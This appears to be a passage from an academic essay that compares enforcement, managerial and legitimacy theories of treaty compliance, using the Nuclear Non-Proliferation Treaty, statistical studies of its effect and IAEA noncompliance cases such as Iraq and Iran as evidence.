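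Downs also questioned the managerial distinction between deliberate breaches and those that come from ambiguity or incapacity. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they can't agree, which gives governments an excuse later. Their disagreement will still be there when a problem arises, whereas states would be glad to clarify a clause that was vague by accident. Governments also decide how much money and attention to give to implementation, so a weak ministry may reflect a choice. If states that breach an agreement are usually given money, others may conclude that compliance is not urgent.

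### Penalties other than sanctions

Economic sanctions are rare, and if they were the only penalties, L would usually be zero. But enforcement theorists use "penalty" more broadly. Downs counts any threatened response, whether or not it is in the treaty, that would offset what a state hopes to gain by cheating. For example, other governments might withhold a promised loan, stop talks on another subject or exclude the state from a later agreement.

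In a book discussed in Thompson (2009), *The rational enforcement of international law*, the American law professor Andrew Guzman divides these costs into reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity means others stop complying too. Retaliation means they punish the cheat in some other way, often harming themselves as well. A loss of reputation means others trust the state's promises less, so it gets worse terms in future negotiations.

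Reciprocity works well for a tariff agreement between two countries, but poorly when the other members can't withdraw their cooperation without hurting themselves. If one government mistreats its citizens, no other government can credibly threaten to mistreat its own in response. Retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates, so Guzman relies mainly on reputation to explain compliance.

Guzman's *Reputation and International Law* argues that a state doesn't improve its reputation by promising what it would do anyway. Iceland and Lesotho could sign a treaty not to invade each other, and nobody would trust either of them more for keeping it. Reputation changes when a state surprises others. Suppose they expect a trustworthy state to comply when the burden is at most 10, and an unreliable one only when it is at most 4. If the burden is 7, complying makes the state look trustworthy and breaching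 makes it look unreliable. If the burden is 50, everyone expects a breach, and the state loses little reputation by committing one.

Reputation may therefore have the least effect on compliance with the deepest treaties. Guzman accepted that reputation only puts "a thumb on the scale" and that other considerations can easily outweigh it. Downs and Jones (2002) argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that its effects are weaker and more complicated than the usual accounts suggest. They added that a state may have several reputations, such as a good one in trade and a bad one on the environment. Guzman replied that such a state would still want to protect its good name in trade. The reply is sound, but it implies that a breach in one field may do the state little harm in another.

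If reputation isn't enough, someone has to punish the cheat, and Thompson calls the difficulty of arranging this the "sanctioners' dilemma". Every member benefits when a penalty restores compliance, but only those who impose it bear the burden, so each would prefer to leave the job to others. The punisher may also suffer politically if other governments see its action as aggression and oppose it. In his model, a state will punish a breach, even against opposition, if ignoring the breach would harm it more than the combined material and political harm from punishing it. Powerful states that benefit greatly from a treaty are the most likely to meet that condition.

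This complicates the claim that fairness is secondary. An unfair penalty can still hurt its target, but a penalty is harder to impose if other governments think it is unlawful or self-serving, and a threat that is too hard to carry out will not deter anyone.

### Deep treaties without enforcement clauses

Downs and colleagues acknowledged that some deep agreements seem to contradict their view. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Neither treaty provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues claimed only that many important future agreements would need enforcement.

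They also questioned whether these treaties were as deep as they looked. The obvious baseline is what the Soviet Union had been building before, but its political system had disappeared by the time they wrote. They likened using that baseline to judging NATO's influence on Germany by the difference between German behaviour during and after the Second World War. The argument is reasonable for the cuts Russia made after 1991 but weaker for the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up. That treaty lasted for three decades, until the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

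Changes inside the Soviet Union may explain more than any penalty could. Downs and colleagues conceded that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas had done more for cooperation and compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still recommended enforcement, because governments know more about how to threaten a penalty than about how to change another state's preferences. The same forces can also weaken a treaty. Downs and colleagues thought the nonproliferation regime was weakening because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper.

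Another possible answer is that each side knew the other could rearm. Dai reads their work as showing that the expectation of punishment for any dramatic breach helped sustain some American-Soviet agreements that had no enforcement clauses. That is plausible, but if the ability to rearm counts as a penalty, nearly every arms treaty has one, and it is hard to imagine a treaty that would count against the theory. Downs admitted that the theory is difficult to test because so many strategies are consistent with it. A fair test on the nuclear record would have to identify what each government had reason to fear before it decided whether to cheat, then check whether its behaviour changed as that threat grew or faded.

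## The legitimacy view: states obey rules they accept as rightful

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, the political scientist Ian Hurd gave three reasons an actor might obey a rule: it fears punishment (coercion), it thinks obeying serves its interests (self-interest), or it believes it ought to obey (legitimacy). Scholars use all three to explain why people obey their own governments, and Hurd saw no good reason to drop legitimacy when explaining why states obey international rules.

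The enforcement view relies on coercion and self-interest, which are closely related because a state under threat also calculates its advantage. Hurd separated the two by their results. Coercion leaves a state worse off than it was before the threat, while following its self-interest leaves it better off than any other available option would have. A country that closes a weapons plant because a stronger neighbour threatens to bomb it has been coerced, whereas one that closes the plant in return for cheap reactor fuel is acting out of self-interest.

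Hurd defined legitimacy as an actor's belief that it should obey a rule or an institution. That belief may rest on what the rule requires, who made it or how they made it. Because the definition concerns only what the actor believes, a government can accept an unjust rule as legitimate or reject a just one.

Other writers use the word differently, which causes confusion. Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, separates legal legitimacy (the law requires obedience), moral legitimacy (morality requires it) and social legitimacy (people believe that law or morality requires it). An independent commission called NATO's bombing over Kosovo "illegal but legitimate", which makes sense only if something can be morally legitimate without being lawful. A theory of compliance needs the social meaning, because a rule's moral worth can affect what a government does only if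 somebody in the government believes in it.

### How a rule becomes part of a state's interests

The belief that a rule is rightful affects behaviour through *internalisation*, in which an actor absorbs an outside rule into its own idea of what it wants. A small child may leave the sweets in a shop alone because a parent is watching. Most adults walk past the same sweets without thinking of stealing them, and would need some special reason to consider it.

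Hurd concluded that researchers may be looking for the wrong thing when they look for states obeying a rule against their own interests, which is often taken as a sign of the rule's legitimacy. Once a state has internalised a rule, the rule has changed what the state takes its interests to be, so it sees no conflict. He suggested looking at how states make decisions instead. A purely self-interested state values a rule only for what it brings and reconsiders it whenever the payoffs change. A state that has internalised a rule still pursues its own advantage, but it takes the rule for granted while doing so.

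Hurd tested this on sovereignty, the rule that states stay out of each other's territory. He argued that fear alone could not uphold the rule, because borders last even where armies don't defend them. Many borders in Western Europe are largely undefended, and Canada could not stop an American invasion. Writing in 1999, he counted only one recognised state eliminated by conquest since 1945, South Vietnam. He accepted that force explained some borders, such as the one between Iran and Iraq in the 1970s and 1980s.

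Self-interest is harder to rule out. Conquest may not be profitable in a modern economy, voters may oppose it, war disrupts trade, and a government may want a reputation for keeping rules. Hurd replied that self-interested governments would keep recalculating whether to respect sovereignty, whereas foreign ministries hardly ever ask that question. But the Chayeses had a simpler explanation, that governments lack the time and staff to reconsider every rule. Thomas treats habit as a separate reason for obeying and points out that a habit may have begun in fear, advantage or conviction. Officials may also never discuss invading a neighbour because they already know it would be clearly against their country's interests.

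### What makes a rule seem legitimate

Hurd's account does not explain why states accept some rules and not others. The international lawyer Thomas Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, looked for the answer in the rules themselves. He thought states see a rule as legitimate when it is made and applied through what the community regards as right process. Such a rule has what he called *compliance pull*, a pressure to obey that comes from the rule's own legitimacy. He named four properties that increase this pull: determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence.

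*Determinacy* means a rule has a clear meaning. A 1958 convention let coastal states claim the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as anyone could exploit its resources, so the boundary moved with drilling technology. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced this with distances and depths that surveyors can measure. A clear rule is harder to evade because it makes some excuses look silly. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, partly over the mining of its harbours. The United States could have ended the case by invoking a right it had reserved to decide for itself which disputes were "domestic" and so outside the court's authority, but it never did. Franck thought no lawyer wanted to tell fifteen judges that mining Nicaragua's harbours was a domestic matter. The United States used other arguments and lost. The clear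 wording limited what its lawyers were willing to argue, but the case doesn't show that it changed American policy in Nicaragua.

*Symbolic validation* comes from the rituals, emblems and history that mark a rule as part of the established order. United Nations peacekeepers carry light weapons and often couldn't defend themselves, but armies usually leave them alone. Franck credited the authority that their blue helmets represent, though he added that this authority works poorly when the two sides still want to fight. A rule's age also helps to legitimize it. After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Security Council and the International Court of Justice both defended the ancient rule of diplomatic immunity. Neither would consider whether the embassy's past help to the Shah's secret police excused the seizure.

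*Adherence* is a rule's connection to higher rules about how to make and apply law. Security Council resolutions usually open with a long list of the articles of the UN Charter and the earlier resolutions that authorise them. The list shows states that the Council is acting within its powers, though it does not change what the resolution requires.

*Coherence* means that a rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules. It is the property that matters most for the NPT, because the treaty openly gives five states a different status from all other states.

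### Whether an unequal rule can be coherent

Franck thought rules could treat states differently and still be coherent. He imagined a plan to relieve poor countries' debts that forgave only the countries whose names began with the letters A to M. Everyone would find this absurd, because no legal system hands out benefits by alphabet. He contrasted it with world trade law. The GATT generally forbade its members to favour some trading partners over others, but it came to let rich members offer better terms to poor ones. He considered this coherent because it served the treaty's purpose of expanding trade for all its members, and because similar exceptions exist elsewhere, such as the allowances the UN makes for its poorest members when it sets their dues.

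The NPT separates states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 from all others. Taken alone, this distinction seems rather arbitrary, since the date of a test has nothing to do with how badly a state needs nuclear weapons or how carefully it would look after them.

The best defence of the cutoff date is that the treaty was meant to stop the number of nuclear powers from growing, and any freeze needs a starting date. On this reading, the cutoff rests on a principle that many other laws share, which is to exempt what already exists. The 1978 rules on oil tankers, for instance, required separate ballast tanks on new ships above a certain size.

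But old tankers are eventually scrapped, while the NPT sets no date by which the five must give up their weapons. The trade exception was also meant to be temporary, and it helped the weakest members, whereas the NPT's exception favours some of the strongest. The treaty's coherence therefore depends heavily on the promise to negotiate on disarmament. If the five are working towards disarmament, their status is a transitional arrangement, but if they intend to keep their weapons indefinitely, the date only marks which states got them first. So the answer depends on what the five have done since 1968 as well as on the text.

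The treaty's rules also vary in determinacy. The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons is fairly clear, while the duty to negotiate on disarmament gives members no way to measure progress. Franck argued that vague duties are easier to evade, and the treaty's vaguest important duty falls most heavily on the privileged states.

Coherence also depends on how members apply the line between states allowed nuclear weapons and the rest. The principle of freezing the number of nuclear-armed states might justify five exceptions, but it is much harder to use it to justify a later favour for a state outside the treaty, such as India's exemption from supply rules.

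Consent supports the treaty's legitimacy. Franck regarded the equality of states as one of the basic rules of international law, but he accepted that a state may sign away part of its equality by treaty, as the members without nuclear weapons did when they joined. Franck did not say how to weigh one property against another, so it is uncertain how far their consent makes up for a lack of coherence.

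### From persons to states

Better evidence that legitimacy affects behaviour comes from research on individuals. Franck drew on *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) by the American psychologist Tom Tyler. Tyler asked people in Chicago how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and interviewed many of them again a year later. He distinguished people who obey a law because they think it just from people who obey because they think the authorities have a right to make the rules. He found that people who thought the authorities legitimate tended to comply more, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught.

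He also found that people who had dealt with the police or the courts judged the authorities more by *procedural fairness* than by whether they had won or lost. They wanted a chance to state their case and officials who were honest and unbiased. If states react in the same way, a government might accept a treaty that disadvantages it, provided it had a real say in the negotiations and officials apply the rules evenly.

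Tyler's evidence about people is much weaker when applied to states, however. He relied on people's own accounts of mostly minor offences, such as speeding, which are very different from building a nuclear weapon. A state also has no single mind that can hold a belief. Hurd treated states as if they could feel obliged to obey a legitimate rule, and admitted that this assumption was contentious. Unlike a driver in traffic court, the diplomats who get a fair hearing at a treaty conference may not be the ones who later decide whether to comply. They may have retired long before a future president considers a weapons programme.

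Whether a state accepts a rule as rightful may also depend on whose beliefs we count. Thomas cites world trade rules, which for decades concerned only a small circle of trade officials, diplomats and academics who broadly accepted them. When the rules began to affect public health and the environment, activists and others joined the argument with different ideas of what made the system legitimate. In the nuclear case, a foreign ministry may accept the NPT as rightful while the army or a nationalist party does not.

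States also differ morally from people. Scherz argues in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* that states, unlike people, have only a very small private sphere in which nobody else may give them orders, because nearly everything a government decides affects its own citizens or people abroad. Her argument is about when states ought to comply, so it doesn't show whether they do. But it is a reason for caution when a government compares itself to a citizen whose freedom is under attack, because the government may mainly be defending its power over other people.

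### Telling the motives apart

Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy can all produce the same behaviour, so the useful cases are those in which they should lead to different behaviour. Suppose that inspectors leave a country for several years. If the state had been complying because of coercion, Hurd would expect the enforcers to have spent heavily on surveillance, and compliance to fall once surveillance stopped. A self-interested state would comply only as long as it benefited from doing so. A state that had internalised the rule would keep complying without being watched, probably for some time even if cheating became advantageous.

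The Soviet whaling fleets cheated on a huge scale while nobody independent was checking, so whatever the Soviet Union said in public, it had not internalised the quotas. Compliance when nobody is looking is harder to interpret, because the state may not want what the rule forbids. The most telling case would be a government that had the means to break the rule, a strong reason to do so and little fear of discovery, but still held back. Such cases are rare, and outsiders may need to wait decades for the archives to open.

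Hurd considered five other kinds of evidence, all of which he thought imperfect. A high rate of compliance shows that states obey, but not why. Leaders' explanations are more informative, though leaders may want to look like good citizens or tough bargainers. A government that breaks a rule but insists that it obeyed must think somebody cares about the rule, though it may also be paying lip service. Researchers can check whether other powerful actors defend a rule under attack, as the Security Council and the court did over the Tehran embassy, but those actors may have their own interests at stake. Finally, researchers can try to rule out coercion and self-interest, as Hurd did in studying sovereignty.

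Hurd's example of a government explaining itself is Japan in 1994, when the Security Council was considering sanctions on North Korea over its secret nuclear programme. Sanctions would have required Japan to stop its Korean residents from sending money to North Korea. That money made up between $600 million and $1.8 billion of North Korea's economy of about $20 billion a year. Japan worked to delay or weaken the sanctions, but announced that it would obey whatever the Council decided. Hurd saw this as a sign of the Council's legitimacy. He conceded that Japan may only have wanted to look like a good member of the community, since it hoped for a permanent seat on the Council. Even then, Japan must have expected other governments to think well of a state that obeyed. The Council did not impose the sanctions, so Japan never had to keep its promise.

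### The charge of circularity

A sceptic may object that all this evidence is too soft, and that scholars see states obeying a rule, infer that the rule is legitimate, and then cite its legitimacy to explain why states obey. Franck's wording is open to this objection. Thomas quotes his earlier definition of legitimacy as a property that "exerts a pull toward compliance" because states believe in the process behind the rule. If compliance is the only evidence of this pull, the theory is circular.

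Hurd agreed that compliance alone is not evidence of legitimacy, but pointed out that it is not evidence of coercion or self-interest either. Some scholars assume that fear keeps order between states until someone proves that beliefs matter, and he saw no justification for that default. Anyone can also invent a selfish motive for an act after the fact. The Chayeses had said that no method could show whether states keep treaties only when it suits them, and Hurd thought they had given up too easily. If the difference between the motives matters, it must have some observable effect.

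This is a good reply to people who dismiss legitimacy without examining their own assumptions, but it only puts the three explanations on an equal footing and doesn't show that legitimacy is at work in any particular case. The enforcement view also has a practical advantage, because researchers can often document threats and sanctions but have to infer beliefs. Franck's four properties partly avoid the circularity. Researchers could rate treaties for clarity or coherence before looking at how states behave, then check whether states obey the higher-rated treaties more. But without agreed weights for the properties, a defender of the theory could explain away almost any result.

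A lack of open opposition is also a poor measure of legitimacy. Scherz criticises researchers who equate the two, because this ignores differences in power. A weak state that depends on a great power for aid may resent a rule but say nothing.

### Conviction as a reason to disobey

Hurd noted that a strong sense of right and wrong often leads people to break laws that conflict with what they believe is legitimate. A government that sincerely believes in the equality of states might reject the NPT for that reason, even if the treaty made it safer, while a purely self-interested government would consider only whether the treaty served its interests.

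But a self-interested government can also use the language of legitimacy. From 1992 Libya campaigned against UN sanctions by arguing that the Security Council did not represent the wider world. Libya had an obvious interest in ending the sanctions, so its complaints are poor evidence of what its leaders believed, but they suggest that Libya expected other governments to care whether the Council was representative.

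The legitimacy view predicts that perceived unfairness in an unequal treaty will weaken cooperation, probably first where members have some discretion. The political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, whom Hurd quotes, thought legitimacy mattered most for work that needs enthusiasm, loyalty and careful judgement. A state that resents the NPT might keep its promise not to build a bomb but decline optional inspections, enforce export controls half-heartedly or refuse to help punish others. The regime would then need more surveillance and penalties to get the same results. Hurd warned that coercion tends to breed resentment and make people less willing to comply without it later, so the penalties could make the problem worse.

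If Tyler's findings carry over to states, members should tolerate the treaty's two tiers more readily when they have a real say in running it and see its rules applied consistently. Selective enforcement might then do more harm than the original inequality, which every member knew about when it joined.

Self-interest could also explain many of these refusals, since inspections are intrusive and export controls cost money. The evidence would favour legitimacy if, among states with similar burdens and security problems, those that thought the treaty less fair cooperated less. It would also favour legitimacy if a state cooperated more after the five took disarmament more seriously, even though its own burdens had not changed. If the harshest critics of the two tiers cooperate as fully as other states, the unfairness they complain of probably has little effect on compliance.

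## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty change behaviour or only record it?

Nearly all the states that promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons have kept their promise. The three theories attribute this to help, fear and a sense of obligation respectively. But most of these states may never have wanted a bomb, in which case their restraint is not evidence for any of the theories. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom CSIS cites, argued that the NPT is an effect of nonproliferation and not its cause.

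### Three kinds of member

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that joining the treaty could restrain some governments but not others. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. They gave up nothing by joining, gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and avoided the scorn of countries that wanted everyone to join. Others planned to seek a bomb but joined reluctantly, because their allies pressed them, they wanted the technology or they feared becoming outcasts. Inspections and the threat of sanctions or force then held them back. In a third group of countries, one government joined willingly and a later one regretted it. The later government might like to leave, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to countries that could stop it.

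All three kinds look the same on a list of members. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to pretend that it doesn't, and other countries may wrongly suspect a government that has no such plans. Even when we can identify the reluctant members, it is hard to tell whether the treaty restrained them. If an ally's pressure was strong enough to make a government sign, that pressure might also have stopped the weapons programme without a treaty.

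Comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look very effective even if it has no effect. Suppose there are 100 states, and joining doesn't change any state's chance of seeking a bomb. Eighty have little interest in one, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of seeking it in any year. The other 20 are interested, and each has a 10 percent chance. If 76 of the uninterested states join but only 4 of the interested ones do, the average chance is about 1 percent a year among members and about 8 percent among non-members, entirely because of which states joined.

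A researcher could correct for this by comparing interested members with interested non-members, and uninterested members with uninterested non-members. In this example, the difference would then disappear. But the researcher would need to know which states are interested.

### What the statistics show

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 earlier statistical studies of the NPT and the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

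These 13 tests were not independent, because so few countries have tried to build a bomb that the studies must have relied on many of the same cases. Weapons programmes are also secret, and scholars disagree about which states had one and when it started and stopped. With so few cases, changing a handful of dates can change a study's conclusion.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to allow for the fact that states choose whether to join. It used data for 1970 to 2000, in which each observation is one country in one year, and worked as follows:

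1. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT by a given year, whether or not it had. They based this partly on its record of joining other treaties, which indicates how willing it was to accept such commitments.
2. They matched observations of members with observations of non-members that were very similar on this estimate and on other measured characteristics.
3. They used the matched observations to estimate how much membership changed the chance that a country would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

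A country outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a country inside it had a 1.14 percent chance, about one-sixth as high. CSIS calls this estimate the most credible statistical answer so far.

But matching can only balance what researchers have measured. A government may readily sign treaties on trade and the environment and still want nuclear weapons. If the measure of willingness to join doesn't separate governments that want nuclear weapons from those that don't, some of the false effect in the invented example will remain.

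A hidden factor might make states both more likely to join the treaty and less likely to seek a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu addressed this with a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn the result. CSIS reports that it would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their findings. A weaker factor could still make the treaty's effect look larger than it is.

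How much a government wants a bomb is an obvious candidate for a hidden factor that strong, though such a factor would be far-fetched in many other fields. Governments conceal this, and it probably strongly influences both whether they join the treaty and whether they later try to build a bomb. The sensitivity analysis makes it less likely that a minor omission produced the result, but it doesn't rule out the sceptics' explanation.

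Hidden factors could also make the treaty look weaker than it is. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares treaty research to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, a useful drug may appear to do nothing. Something similar could happen with the NPT if powerful states pressed hardest for membership where they most feared a weapons programme. A disproportionate number of members would then be tempted to build weapons, and their breaches would make the treaty look less effective.

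### Why better methods may not settle it

Researchers can't test the effect of the NPT by experiment. They would need to run history with and without the treaty, or at least assign membership by lottery so that members and non-members had the same average interest in nuclear weapons. CSIS suggests that the question of the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the cause is so entangled with other things that researchers can't isolate its effect with the evidence available.

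One possible solution is an instrumental variable, here something that pushed some states to join the treaty but was otherwise unrelated to whether they sought a bomb. Such a variable is hard to think of. An alliance with the United States, for example, may have made a country more likely to join, but it also protected the country, which made a bomb less necessary.

CSIS relies on other evidence to judge that the treaty has probably helped. Inspections produced information that other governments used when they imposed sanctions or threatened force, and the risk of discovery probably deterred some governments from starting weapons programmes. Deterred governments leave no trace in the data, so the lack of proof doesn't count against deterrence, but the record would look the same if hardly any governments had been deterred.

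### The dispute over the IMF

Political scientists have had a similar argument about a treaty for which there is much better data. Members that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as those to a foreign supplier. Each member can decide when to accept this obligation. In Von Stein's data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted it restricted payments in about 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for the others.

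Beth Simmons had earlier studied the same data and found that, after she allowed for other measured differences, accepting the obligation made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein noticed that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before signature. Once she allowed for other measured factors, countries about to sign behaved no differently from those that had already signed.

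The Fund's procedure helps explain this. Its officials usually encouraged a country to remove its restrictions before signing, so signatories would tend to comply even if signing had no effect. Von Stein also thought that governments which cared more about open markets, or about their standing with the Fund, would be more likely both to sign and to comply. She built a statistical model to account for these unmeasured attitudes and concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

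Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. Ratification takes political effort, which discourages governments that don't intend to comply. Governments that sign in good faith may later face an unexpected crisis, but they should try harder than non-signatories to avoid imposing restrictions, because breaking their promise would damage their reputation.

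Simmons and Hopkins also disputed von Stein's statistics. She estimated the treaty's effect at 13 percentage points, compared with about 27 in the original estimate, and attributed the difference to selection. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only her correction for selection, the estimate rose to about 16 points. Most of the difference came from other decisions, especially how to allow for the time since a country last imposed restrictions. They also argued that her method was statistically inconsistent, meaning it wouldn't reach the right answer even with unlimited data. When they matched similar countries instead, they found an effect close to the original 27 points.

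Simmons and Hopkins made the stronger statistical argument, although their matching, like Fuhrmann and Lupu's, couldn't adjust for attitudes that nobody had measured. They were also right that a treaty that screens states can constrain them too.

Their argument about early compliance is harder to assess. They suggested that a government planning to sign may reform first to be sure it can comply, in which case the treaty influences its behaviour before binding it. But a government might also reform for other reasons and sign to mark the decision. South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them shortly before joining the NPT in 1991. We can't tell from the order of events whether the prospect of membership helped persuade its leaders to disarm or whether they joined because they had already given up the weapons.

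The IMF figures don't transfer to the NPT because the two treaties' backers recruited members differently. The Fund discouraged countries from signing before they were ready, whereas the NPT's supporters wanted nearly everyone to join. Signing also demanded little of a government that didn't want a bomb, and a government that did want one could gain technology and a respectable appearance. The NPT therefore probably did a poor job of screening out opportunists, and Iraq and Libya both joined and cheated. Their cheating disproves the extreme claim that only states uninterested in a bomb joined, but it is little evidence that the treaty restrained anyone.

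### When restraint depends on what others do

The comparisons so far have been between one state inside the treaty and a similar state outside it. Kaplow, in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), looks at how members affect one another. He asks why the nonproliferation regime seems to have succeeded when most people expected it to do little. He argues that members' willingness to comply depends on whether they expect others to comply. They can't know this for certain, so the regime's track record is their best source of information. Years with few violations make members more likely to comply, while widespread cheating makes them more likely to cheat. He supports this with a history of Japan's deliberations over nuclear weapons and statistical tests on weapons programmes among NPT members.

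These tests look only at members, so differences between states that join and states that stay out can't explain the result. Other factors still could. For example, international tension might lead several members to start weapons programmes independently, making it look as if one violation had encouraged the next.

If Kaplow is right, it is harder to say which states would have stayed non-nuclear anyway. A government may have no interest in a bomb because it trusts its neighbours not to build one, and it may trust them partly because inspectors visit their nuclear plants. That government would probably have stayed non-nuclear if it alone had refused to sign, but perhaps not if there had been no treaty.

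Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison can't capture this wider effect, because the NPT also existed for the non-members they studied. Many of India's neighbours, for example, were members. Simmons points out more generally that comparing members with non-members may underestimate a treaty's influence, because states that never ratified it may still adopt its norms. So the gap between 6.65 and 1.14 percent could be larger than the effect of signing and still smaller than the effect of having a treaty at all.

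Membership may also change how other governments treat a state that cheats. In a chapter called *Enforcement*, Kaplow uses data on the regime's various agreements and finds that violators more deeply embedded in the regime are less likely to face costly punishment. He argues that other governments use a violator's memberships to judge what it wants, and therefore whether punishment would work and how much harm the violation would do if it continued. This finding counts against the view that membership restrains states by exposing them to harsher penalties. A state that wanted a bomb might join more agreements in the hope of lenient treatment.

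A newer article, Peh and Park's *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, defends the treaty for its role in detection, to which they think screening contributes along with monitoring and verification. They argue that critics overlook this role when they cite North Korea, as they often do, as proof that the treaty failed. The argument is a useful correction, because a treaty that reveals which governments are dangerous is worth having even if it changes none of them. But in North Korea's case, the response to detection did not prevent a bomb.

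### From an effect to its cause

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures are right and the treaty caused the whole difference, all three theories could explain it. Safeguards may have clarified what states had to do and reassured their neighbours, as managerial scholars would expect. Inspections may have made cheating easier to discover and punish. Or governments may have felt bound by their promise. A single estimate of the effect of membership does not separate these explanations.

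The treaty's estimated effect may also include influences from outside the treaty. *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons partly to American policy, which combined persuasion and coercion with support for international institutions and norms of restraint. If American pressure led a country both to join the NPT and to abandon its plans for a bomb, a statistical model could wrongly attribute the abandonment to the treaty. CSIS also mentions a model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in which the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to restrain their allies.

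To separate the mechanisms, researchers need cases in which one changed while the others stayed roughly constant. Stronger inspections are a poor test, because both managerial and enforcement scholars expect them to help. A change in the likely penalty is a better test if the rules and inspections stay the same. American legislation made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, and *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that selection effects have hidden most of the sanctions' success. The equivalent test for the managerial view is whether states correct breaches after receiving an explanation or technical help, without being threatened.

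Records of private decisions could help too. If officials rejected a bomb because they expected sanctions, that would support the enforcement view. If they thought they could get away with building one but refused to break a promise, that would support the legitimacy view. Some motives would be harder to classify. CSIS notes that companies running nuclear power plants may press their government to comply to avoid disruption to their business. An enforcement theorist would call the possible disruption a penalty, even if no foreign government had made a threat.

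The most useful cases may be those in which new leaders inherited membership, because their predecessors' lack of interest in a bomb can't explain what the new leaders did later. The government that took power in Iran in 1979 inherited the Shah's membership of the NPT and hid nuclear work from inspectors for years without leaving the treaty. Membership didn't stop the hidden work, but Iran's leaders evidently saw some advantage in staying, perhaps because they feared punishment, valued the benefits of membership or both.

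## Are nuclear breaches caused by confusion, incapacity or calculation?

The IAEA's Board of Governors has formally found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The managerial view would be stronger if at least some of these governments had misunderstood the rules or lacked the means to follow them.

Here, *confusion* means that officials did not realise they had to declare something, or had a reasonable argument that they did not have to. *Incapacity* means that they knew the rule but lacked the staff, equipment or control over their own laboratories to follow it. *Calculation* means that they knew the rule, could have followed it and chose not to. A government may have wanted a bomb out of fear or for prestige, but we cannot infer from either motive whether it understood what it had promised.

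Concealment is the best evidence that a state knew it was breaking the rules, since officials seldom lie about what they think is allowed. It isn't conclusive, because a government that expects an air strike has another reason to hide its plants. But safeguards require the government to disclose them only to the IAEA, which is supposed to keep the details confidential.

### The six states

Iraq is the clearest case of a calculated breach. It ran several secret projects to enrich uranium and separated a few grams of plutonium without reporting it. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, and even then Iraqi guards fired warning shots to stop them photographing a convoy of enrichment equipment. The IAEA Board found Iraq in noncompliance in July 1991 and reported it to the UN Security Council.

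Romania's breach involved less than a gram of plutonium, which scientists secretly separated in 1985 under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The government that replaced him told the IAEA and asked for an inspection, and in 1992 its Board reported the matter to the Security Council for information only. The breach is unlikely to have been an oversight, because safeguards exist to detect work such as separating plutonium, but there is little public evidence about who ordered it.

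North Korea told inspectors in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, but North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board found it in noncompliance in April 1993. Peh and Park credit the inspectors with exposing the violations, which made possible both UN action and the 1994 Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States to freeze the plutonium programme.

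After secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up a weapons programme it had hidden for years. The IAEA's Board found it in noncompliance in March 2004, but commended its cooperation and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, took this as proof that a formal finding need not lead to sanctions. As a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, he knew the cases well, but he was also defending his department's work.

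Iran's hidden nuclear work began to come out in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran had tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with 1.6 kilograms of undeclared uranium gas, and had used hundreds of kilograms of other uranium compounds in undeclared experiments. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had "concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities". According to Goldschmidt, the Board held back mainly because Iran told the agency, on the day of the report, that it would sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment.

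For almost two years the agency and three European governments asked questions, obtained explanations and accepted promises of correction, much as the Chayeses would have advised. Iran answered some of the questions, but in the summer of 2004 it said it would resume enrichment-related work. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The managerial process had a fairly generous trial and failed, but it was not a pure trial of management, because Iran knew throughout that the Europeans might seek a referral to the Council.

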